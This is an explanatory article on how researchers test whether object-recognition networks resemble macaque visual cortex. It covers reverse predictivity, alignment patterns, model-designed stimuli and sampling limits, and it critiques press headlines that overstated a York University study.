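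This is good independent support for reversing the prediction, since it comes from a different laboratory, species and set of models. The objection from the Toronto experiment applies here too, because a network whose neighbouring units respond alike probably varies in fewer independent directions, and that alone would make it easier to predict. But the reverse score was highest for an intermediate constraint, whereas simplification alone should have made it highest for the strongest. The result also agrees with the earlier evidence about layout, which helps because a measure can separate models for reasons unrelated to the brain. Thobani and colleagues have not yet worked out how much recording only some of the neurons affects the brain-to-model direction.

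Their approach includes prediction in both directions, so unlike a reverse score alone, it also detects when a model lacks some of the brain's features. The York analysis is more useful for locating surplus features because it ranks individual units and relates them to behaviour, which an overall similarity score cannot do.

### How an area relates to its neighbours

A model layer can predict V1 well without resembling V1 in particular, since it may predict every other visual area just as well. Höfling and colleagues devised a test for this. They compare the responses of one area in one person with those of each of 19 visual areas in another person. The 19 scores are the area's alignment pattern. They then replace the first person's brain area with a model layer, compute a second set of scores and correlate the two sets.

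A made-up example with only four brain areas shows what the comparison adds. Each score is relative to the score an area usually gets when it is compared with the same area in another person.

| Compared with a person's brain | V1 | V2 | V4 | Face area | Correlation with the top row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's V1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | |
| Layer of model A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.997 |
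| Layer of model B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.36 |

Both layers score 0.9 for V1, so they would tie on an ordinary benchmark. But model B's layer matches the face area nearly as well as it matches V1, even though V1 itself is not a close match for the face area.

The correlation does not depend on the overall level of the scores. Halving every number in model A's row would leave its correlation at 0.997, even though the layer would then match V1 poorly. Höfling and colleagues therefore looked for models that did as well as the best on both the ordinary score and the pattern.

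The patterns were highly consistent across the ten people, and each area had its own pattern. The researchers also compared the patterns with a map of the brain's nerve-fibre connections, averaged over 1,065 other people. The two agreed better than chance in six of the areas, including V1, V2 and V3, so the patterns in at least those areas are unlikely to be an accident of the scans.

Models that had tied on a single area now got different results. None reproduced the brain's patterns as closely as another person's brain did, and the model with the best score for an area often did not have the best pattern. V-JEPA 2, the video model that had led the ordinary ranking, did badly. Using both requirements, Höfling and colleagues could rule out the V-JEPA models for most areas. These models had the same weakness as model B, since under linear prediction they matched V1 and higher areas about equally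 well.

The York study has no equivalent check because it recorded only from IT cortex. If neurons in V4 could predict a layer's units equally well, a high reverse score would not show that the layer resembled IT cortex specifically. With recordings from several areas, researchers could calculate a reverse score for each area and look for the same kind of pattern.

Alignment patterns are less sensitive to surplus units, which linear prediction can ignore. The researchers' main results use representational similarity analysis, in which every unit has some effect, but units that vary little have hardly any. When a model fails, its alignment pattern does not show which units are responsible.

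### Which parts of the brain's response a model recovers

Two models can explain the same share of a brain area's responses but different parts of them. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to identify which parts each model explains. The researchers studied areas V1 to V4 using scans of eight people from the Natural Scenes Dataset, each of whom had seen the same 515 photographs at least three times.

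They first identify which parts of a person's response are reproducible. They split the repeated showings of each picture into two halves and predict one half's responses from the other's. The predictions vary along a limited number of directions, and the directions that recur across many random splits form the reference. Each direction has a weight, ω, that reflects how consistently it appears. On average, three directions accounted for 88.6% of the total weight.

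The researchers then predict the same responses from a model, or from someone else's brain, and check which of the reference directions the predictions contain. For a reference direction u, the coverage is

coverage = ‖Qᵀu‖²

where the columns of Q are the independent directions along which the predictions vary. Coverage is 1 if the predictions fully contain u and 0 if they vary only at right angles to it. A weighted average then combines the directions. If the first has a weight of 0.9 and a coverage of 1, and the second has a weight of 0.3 and a coverage of 0.2, the average is (0.9 + 0.06) / 1.2, or 0.8. The recovery profile lists this average for the first direction, the first two, and so on up to ten.

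The standard is other people's brains, whose coverage was 0.959 for the leading direction and 0.868 for the first ten. People therefore share most, but not all, of the reproducible directions.

Nakamura and colleagues then compared four networks trained on ImageNet with untrained copies that had random weights. In 29 comparisons, the trained and untrained copies of a network predicted the brain with accuracies within 0.01 of each other, but the trained copy's average coverage was 0.149 higher. For comparison, the researchers looked at pairs of human brains that predicted a third person's brain equally well. In nine-tenths of those pairs, coverage differed by no more than 0.035. The difference between trained and untrained networks was larger than that in 23 of the 29 comparisons, and the trained network had the higher coverage in 21 of those 23.

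This result clearly shows that equal prediction scores can conceal a difference. But coverage counts a direction as recovered if the predictions vary along it, even if they vary in the wrong way for many pictures, so Nakamura and colleagues warn against reading it as accuracy. The gap remained when they restricted every fit to two or three directions, so it does not seem to arise because some fits use more directions and have more chances to cover the reference. The work stops at V4, so it is still unknown whether trained and untrained networks differ in the same way in IT cortex.

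Recovery profiles and reverse predictivity complement each other. A profile shows which reproducible parts of the brain's response a model fails to capture, which a reverse score cannot show. But a profile, like a forward score, does not reflect a model's surplus units. Nakamura and colleagues suggest also using their fits to study reverse predictivity. Researchers could then use a single set of recordings to list what the model and the brain each lack.

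### Driving neurons with images that a model designs

All of these comparisons use a fixed set of pictures or clips, in which some features tend to occur together. A neuron might respond to the outline of a face while a model predicts the neuron's response from the texture of hair. The prediction would work on most photographs, because heads usually have both features. To find the mistake, an experimenter needs pictures in which the texture changes but the outline stays the same.

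A group at Harvard University uses the models themselves to produce such pictures. *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot experiment with two macaques. The group recorded from face patches, parts of IT cortex where neurons respond strongly to faces, and compared a ResNet-50 with ordinary training to one with adversarial training. In adversarial training, a network learns from pictures with tiny alterations designed to fool it, which makes it less sensitive to those alterations.

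The researchers fitted both networks to the neurons using 800 photographs, and the two predicted responses to new photographs about equally well. They then used feature accentuation, which gradually changes a picture in whatever way most alters the model's predicted response. For each of the five most reliable recording sites, they turned each of 10 photographs into a series of 11 pictures. The model's predicted responses rose in even steps across each series, from well below the neuron's response to the original photograph to well above it. The researchers showed the monkey the pictures the next day.

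| Correlation between intended and recorded responses | Adversarial training | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| First monkey | 0.855 | 0.470 |
| Second monkey | 0.711 | 0.308 |

The pictures from the adversarially trained network emphasised the contours of faces, while those from the ordinary network tended to change hair and fur. Prince and colleagues also made pictures that one network predicted would make the neurons fire strongly and the other predicted would suppress them. Only the adversarially trained network's predictions correlated positively with the neurons' actual responses.

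Five sites per monkey, all in face patches, would be weak evidence for a general claim. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, summarised a larger experiment with five macaques, recordings from V3, V4 and the front of IT cortex, and ten networks. All the networks except AlexNet predicted responses to natural images with similar accuracy, but they produced very different pictures. Those from the adversarially trained ResNet and Vision Transformer consistently moved the neurons' firing in the intended direction, with correlations above 0.8 at some sites. These pictures again looked more like altered shapes, while the other networks' pictures looked more like altered textures.

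The group's fullest account appeared on the Kempner Institute's website on 29 October 2026. The 11 target firing rates extended far beyond a neuron's natural range, so the models had to extrapolate as well as interpolate. Again, models that had looked equally good at prediction differed in how precisely they could control firing.

*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) studied models fitted to areas of the human brain that respond to faces, places and bodies, and altered pictures by amounts too small to see. These alterations drastically changed the responses that a standard CLIP network predicted but barely changed a more robust model's predictions.

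### Why a good predictor can be a poor controller

Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, trace the problem to the regression. Natural pictures vary a lot in some features and very little in others, such as very fine detail. A wrong weight on a feature that hardly varies barely affects the predictions, so the regression does little to correct it. But when a model designs a picture, it changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so the wrong weight has a large effect.

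Suppose a neuron responds only to a shape feature, with a weight of 1. The regression gets that weight right but also gives fine detail a weight of 3 instead of zero. In ordinary photographs, shape has a standard deviation of 10 and detail one of 0.5, and the two vary independently. The mistake adds a variance of 3² × 0.5² = 2.25 to a true variance of 100, so the predictions still share about 98% of their variance with the neuron's responses.

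Now suppose researchers use the model to design a picture that should raise the neuron's response by 20. The model changes shape and detail in the ratio 1 to 3, so shape rises by 2 and detail by 6. The predicted increase is 1 × 2 + 3 × 6 = 20. The neuron's response rises by only 2, because detail doesn't affect it. The picture also has far more fine detail than any photograph, since the rise of 6 in detail is twelve times the usual spread.

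This fits the group's observation that models that failed at control tended to add fine detail that had little effect on the neurons. Some of these models could still predict which of another model's pictures would work. In the invented case, the faulty regression would still make accurate predictions for a picture with more shape and the usual amount of detail. The theory also predicts that the number of images, the number of features and the noise in the recordings determine when control will fail, so part of a model's failure may come from the fitting rather than the network.

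Reverse predictivity can go wrong in the same way as forward predictivity because it also relies on a fixed set of images. If fur and animal outlines occur together in those images, neurons that respond to outlines will predict a unit that responds to fur. The unit would then count as common even though no neuron responds to fur. The drawings and outlines in the York study reduce this risk, but a control experiment tests for it directly.

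The control experiment misses surplus units too, because units with no weight in the regression don't affect the design of the pictures. It also takes much more work, because each model needs its own pictures and the animal has to see them in a new recording session, while a reverse score can come from existing recordings.

Researchers could combine the two by applying feature accentuation to the unique units. They would alter photographs so that a unique unit's activation rose in steps, then show the pictures to a monkey. If no recorded neuron's firing changed with the activation, that would be stronger evidence than a failed regression that IT cortex lacks the feature. If some neurons' firing did, the regression probably missed the match because the original pictures varied too little in that feature.

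## Does the asymmetry show that AI sees differently?

Kar told York University that today's AI systems seem to solve visual tasks partly with "internal strategies that the brain may not use". To get from a low reverse score to that conclusion takes four steps:

1. Recorded neurons predict many of a model's units poorly.
2. The poor predictions are not an artefact of the measurement.
3. The poorly predicted units therefore respond to features that the brain does not use.
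4. The model therefore recognises objects partly by other means than the brain does.

There is good evidence that neurons predict many units poorly. The York researchers found this in four very different networks, and a Toronto group found it in a fifth with older recordings. The rest of the argument is harder to establish.

### Features that the electrodes miss

Suppose IT cortex carries four features, a, b, c and d, and a model has one unit for each, but the electrodes record only neurons that respond to a and b. The forward score would be 100% and the reverse score 50%, the same as for the earlier invented model with two features that the brain lacked. The scores alone cannot show whether c and d are missing from the brain or only from the recordings.

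Gaps of this kind are plausible in IT cortex. Each array covers a square less than 4 millimetres across, and neurons with similar preferences tend to cluster, as they do in the face patches. An array between two clusters could miss both. If surgeons place the arrays in similar positions in two monkeys, the recordings from both animals may miss the same features and still predict each other well.

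Having few electrodes can distort the comparison even when every site responds to a bit of everything. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, studied how well the main directions of variation in a sample of neurons match those of the whole population. The strongest directions still show up in a small sample, but the weaker ones get mixed together, so matching the brain along them adds little to a model's score. In one simulation, the researchers compared a population with an exact copy of itself. The similarity should have been 1, but it was much lower with about 20 sampled neurons. In another, a sample of 30 neurons reversed the ranking of two models, because the model that was really closer to the brain matched it along weaker directions. Kang and colleagues worked mainly with CKA and a related measure, but they note that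 sampling distorts regression scores too.

A calculation for an invented brain gives an idea of how large the effect could be for reverse predictivity. Suppose that the brain carries an endless list of independent features, and that the variance of the i-th feature is proportional to 1/i^1.2, a rate of decline that Kang and colleagues also used in their simulations. Each recorded site responds to a random mixture of all the features. With no noise and unlimited images, a regression on N sites recovers roughly this share of feature i:

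share = 1 / (1 + (i/k)^1.2), where k ≈ N / 5.24

| Feature's rank | Share recovered from 288 sites | Share recovered from 2,000 sites |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | over 99% |
| 10 | 89% | 99% |
| 100 | 33% | 83% |
| 300 | 12% | 57% |

A model with one unit for each of the first 300 features would show a large asymmetry, even though it would contain nothing that the brain lacks. Its forward score would be about 71%, because those features account for that much of the neurons' variance, but its reverse score from 288 sites would be only about 32%.

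The York researchers answer the sampling objection by pointing out that neurons from one monkey predict another monkey's neurons without such a mismatch, even though the electrodes are just as sparse. This rules out the simplest version of the objection, that a few hundred sites are too few to predict anything, but not the version in the calculation. There, a second invented brain, with the same features in different random mixtures, would score about 58%, well above the model's 32%. Its neurons respond mostly to the strong features, which a small sample captures well, while the model has as many units for the 300th feature as for the first.

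That model would still differ from the brain in emphasis, responding strongly to features that the brain represents only weakly. The Toronto experiment partly fits this reading. When Kostousov and colleagues trained a network to concentrate its variance in fewer directions, the reverse score more than doubled.

The number of sites needed depends on the question. *Comparison Against Task Driven Artificial Neural Networks Reveals Functional Organization* (2019) measured the similarity between the image network VGG-16 and samples of its own units. The scores were far too low until a sample included about 2,000 units, although about 1,000 were enough to identify which layer the sample came from. Small groups of biological neurons can look just as unlike one another. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) compared groups of 40 neurons from the same brain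 region and found that the true similarity between two groups was most likely between 0.25 and 0.75, where 1 is the similarity of a group to itself on repeated showings.

*Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) is more encouraging. It compared four networks with recordings from V1, V4 and IT cortex in two monkeys. With 100 neurons, the researchers could estimate the relationships among these systems fairly well from only 100 images. By that standard, the York recordings are large enough to compare whole systems. But the argument about foreign features requires showing that a particular unit has no counterpart in the brain, which is harder than ranking systems by their overall similarity.

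A useful control would be to pick 288 units at random from a network layer and use them to predict the layer's other units. If they explained only 30% of the variance, a score of 12% from a monkey's neurons would be much weaker evidence of a mismatch between network and brain than if they explained 90%. Researchers could also plot the reverse score against the number of recording sites. If the score was still climbing steeply at 288 sites, that would suggest too few sites were sampled, whereas a curve that had flattened at a low level would suggest a real mismatch.

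### Relationships that a weighted sum misses

The regression also assumes that weighted sums are enough to translate one system's responses into another's. Thobani and colleagues found that the activation function, the simple rule each unit applies to its weighted sum, undermines this assumption even between retrained copies of one network.

Thobani and colleagues compare the value before the function to the average input a neuron receives at its synapses, and the value after it to the neuron's firing rate. Electrodes like those in the York study record spikes, so they measure activity after the linear relationship has weakened.

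The Toronto result limits how much of the asymmetry this can explain. Kostousov and colleagues tested a layer that comes just before an activation function in a standard ResNet-50, so that function could not have distorted the units' values. The neurons still explained only 12% of the variance in the ordinary network. The neurons' own thresholds may have lowered this score, but the scores between monkeys are much higher even though thresholds lower those too.

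### Missing from the recording, from IT cortex or from the brain

Even if much denser recordings and a more flexible mapping confirmed that IT cortex lacks a certain model feature, the feature could still be somewhere else in the brain. Mahner and colleagues found features that were specific to individual networks, and the ones people could interpret tended to be visual properties, such as colour or texture, rather than kinds of object. Neurons early in the visual pathway respond to properties like these, so a late layer of a network may just keep more of this detail than IT cortex does. Recordings from V1 and V4 could test this. If it is true, neurons there should predict some of the model units that IT neurons cannot.

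The laboratory usually averages a site's activity over a tenth of a second, so its data would also miss a feature that appeared only in the brain's later activity.

Even a feature truly absent from the brain would be part of a network's strategy only if it affected the network's decisions, and the comparison of common and unique units did not test this. Such features also would not necessarily amount to a single artificial way of seeing. Mahner and colleagues found that most of their 162 networks had both widely shared features and features largely their own. If the units that neurons fail to predict belong mainly to the second kind, each network differs from the brain in its own way, and "AI sees differently" is misleading as a general statement.

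A difference in features also doesn't establish a difference in mechanism, because reverse predictivity compares two systems' responses and does not examine the steps that produced them. Two systems that compute in similar ways could learn different features from different pictures, and a network that passes signals only forwards could arrive at the same features as a brain that relies on feedback.

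Other experiments examine processing more directly. Neuroscience News' *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (2026) reports that primate brains shift their spatial coordinates during an optical illusion, while AI vision networks do not. The article calls for AI whose computations depend on what came before. Standard image networks lack this memory and give the same activations for a picture whatever preceded it. A network could therefore score perfectly on both forward and reverse predictivity for single pictures and still lack the brain's sensitivity to what came before.

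Some networks failed and others did well in the control experiments at Harvard's Kempner Institute, which is another reason not to assume that every image network fails to match the brain in the same way.

### Learning by different means

Two 2026 studies comparing how networks and brains learn appear to conflict. One found that learning signals in networks do not match the organisation of human brain activity. The other found that networks and monkeys changed in parallel as they learned to recognise objects.

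Networks usually learn by backpropagation. After a network processes an image, the training program measures the error at the output and works backwards through the layers to calculate how each weight should change. The signals it passes back are called gradients. The brain cannot run this procedure in its textbook form, but some neuroscientists have proposed that its feedback connections carry equivalent signals. If so, gradients should help predict brain activity. The brain's equivalent signals should also appear after the forward signals, and in the opposite order, from late visual areas to early ones.

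In *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues (2026) tested these predictions with eight vision models. They located brain activity in eight people with fMRI and timed it in four others with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. For each image, they calculated each model's activations and gradients, then used ridge regression to predict the brain's responses from them.

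The gradients improved predictions of brain activity with the number of predictors held constant. A mixture of 150 components from the activations and 150 from the gradients predicted better than 300 components from the activations alone. The gain was largest in higher visual areas and between about 0.5 and 1.7 seconds after the image appeared.

However, the gradients matched the brain in the wrong order. In the group's detailed analysis of one model, DINOv3, activations from deeper layers matched later visual areas and peaked later. Gradients from all layers peaked at the same time as the last layer's activations. Their spatial order also tended to be the reverse of the activations' order, with the deepest layers' gradients best matching early visual areas. Raugel and colleagues conclude that networks and brains may share representations but probably learn them through fundamentally different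 mechanisms.

The evidence for that conclusion is suggestive. The spatial trend for gradients was weak, with a correlation of −0.27, and neither fMRI nor MEG can detect changes at individual synapses. The volunteers were looking at pictures and showed no sign of learning a new visual skill, so the signals that change their brains during learning may have been faint or absent. Different ways of learning can also lead to the same way of seeing, just as two pupils can learn long division from different teachers and then do it the same way.

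In the other study, *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*, Kar and two colleagues at MIT (Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar, 2026) trained three macaques to match pictures of eight kinds of object and compared their IT cortex with that of three untrained macaques. The pictures showed the objects at varying positions, sizes and angles, against unrelated backgrounds.

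Training changed IT cortex modestly. The typical recording site was 63% more selective for the trained objects. With 159 sites from each group, a linear decoder's accuracy, adjusted for guessing, was about 23% higher for the trained monkeys. This gain was much smaller than the improvement in the monkeys' behaviour, so most of the learning probably happened in areas that receive signals from IT cortex. A control comparison of one trained and one untrained monkey showed no clear benefit for ten objects not used in training.

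The researchers then trained networks on the same 800 pictures. They started with 11 networks already trained on large image collections and produced 660 versions using different training methods and settings. Of these, 208 recognised new pictures of the objects about as well as the trained monkeys. For each of these, the researchers took the layer that best predicted the untrained monkeys' neurons and measured how training had changed it. In 59 networks, the changes matched the differences in IT cortex on all three measures: selectivity, decoding accuracy and how tightly the responses grouped pictures of the same object.

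Those 59 networks also best predicted an effect that the monkeys' training had not targeted. The trained monkeys' IT cortex carried more information about an object's size and position, but not clearly more about its rotation, and the networks showed the same pattern. This is stronger evidence than the original match because the researchers had not selected the networks for this pattern.

The three training methods produced matching networks about equally often, so the parallel is in outcomes and does not identify how the brain learns. Sörensen and colleagues use gradient descent, the standard method of reducing errors step by step, to calculate how a visual system should change to perform a task. They do not claim that neurons carry it out. York University's *Learning to identify new objects reshapes parts of the brain, research finds* likewise describes the networks as useful "even if the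 brain does not learn in the same way". The results therefore do not contradict the findings of Raugel and colleagues. The comparison is also limited because the researchers compared different animals instead of following the same ones through training.

A layer could pass all three measures with thousands of surplus units that no recorded neuron predicts, because the researchers chose the layer by forward prediction and summarised its changes as a whole. Kar argued in March that a model is a poor hypothesis about the brain if neurons cannot predict what happens inside it. His July study suggests a more limited conclusion, that such a model may be a poor guide to what individual neurons do but still correctly predict how a population of them changes with training.

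### Headlines about the human brain

The press coverage in November 2026 went further than the evidence. Pudhari News' *AI Human Brain Study*, a report in Marathi, said that AI does not work like the human brain. InternetUA's *ШІ виявився не таким схожим на людський мозок, як вважали вчені* (2026) made a similar claim in its Ukrainian headline, that AI turned out to be less like the human brain than scientists had thought. Al Bayan's headline also contrasted AI with the human brain.

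All the neural recordings came from macaques, none from the human participants. The journalists may not have known this, because York University's announcement refers to "primate" brains and never mentions monkeys. It also says AI models are assumed to see the world as a human brain does, which makes it easy to read "primate" as "human."

It is reasonable to hypothesise that the result extends to people, because monkeys and people find many of the same pictures difficult and have similarly organised ventral streams. Thobani and colleagues have already predicted model responses from human fMRI data, so a human version of the test is possible. But fMRI averages over many neurons, so a feature that only a few of them encode could easily be lost. The sampling objection would therefore apply even more strongly to a low score in people than to one in monkeys.

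Pudhari News also credits the work to the "University of York" in its English description and keywords. The study comes from York University in Toronto, not the University of York in England. The mistake is easy to make in translation because the Marathi and Ukrainian phrases for "York university" can mean either.

Many scientists had used image networks as the best available models of the ventral stream, and they had known about mismatches for years, as the early Brain-Score results show. Both headlines overstate this view by suggesting that scientists believed AI worked like the brain until this study.

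The word "AI" is also too broad, since the York researchers tested networks that recognise objects in still pictures. York University's announcement says that scientists use similar models for hearing, language and movement, and that it would be a problem if those did not work as expected either. That concern is a reason to run the test on those models, but it isn't evidence of how they would score. The toolkit should make the test fairly easy to run wherever suitable recordings exist.

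The announcement also calls the mismatch a potential flaw in AI and warns that the difference between models and brains will widen if nobody corrects it. A feature that the brain lacks is a flaw in a model meant to explain the brain, but not for an engineer if it helps a network recognise objects reliably. Muzellec reports that more training on a single task lowers reverse predictivity, which is some evidence that the difference will widen. But to establish a trend, researchers would need to score networks from successive years on the same recordings, as Linsley and colleagues did for forward predictivity.

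### Autism research and clinical use

In its announcement, York University suggests that more brain-like models could one day help people with conditions ranging from autism to post-traumatic stress disorder, but it calls using current models in experiments and to understand human behaviour "fraught". Kar's autism programme, for example, starts from a model of the neurotypical brain and looks for changes that would account for how autistic people see. If the model is wrong, the programme may identify the wrong changes.

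For example, suppose a group of model units tracks how non-autistic adults judge facial expressions, and weakening those units makes the model's judgements resemble those of autistic adults. A researcher might conclude that the corresponding neurons respond more weakly in autism. If the units have no corresponding neurons, the model has reproduced the behaviour for a reason that does not apply to people. A treatment or brain-imaging study based on the researcher's conclusion would then have the wrong target.

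Reverse predictivity could help here by identifying which units to distrust. A researcher could repeat the analysis with only the common units and see whether the result still holds. This check would be sensible but not sufficient, because whether a unit is classed as common or unique depends on the pictures used. Faces are only one of the York study's ten kinds of object, and in the similar 2019 image set most of the face pictures were renderings of a three-dimensional model, which vary in angle and size but probably very little in expression. Such pictures would reveal little about neurons that respond to expressions, so a unit that does have a counterpart in the brain could be classed as unique. For research on expressions, researchers would have to identify the common and unique units again with pictures of many faces.

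The July study raises similar hopes for education. Kar told York University that the approach may eventually help explain why some children struggle to recognise letters across fonts or tell faces apart. The monkeys in that study were adult males that had learned eight kinds of object, and the networks that matched them were first trained on large collections of photographs. Children learning to read differ from both, so the models' predictions would need testing in children before anyone designed lessons around them.
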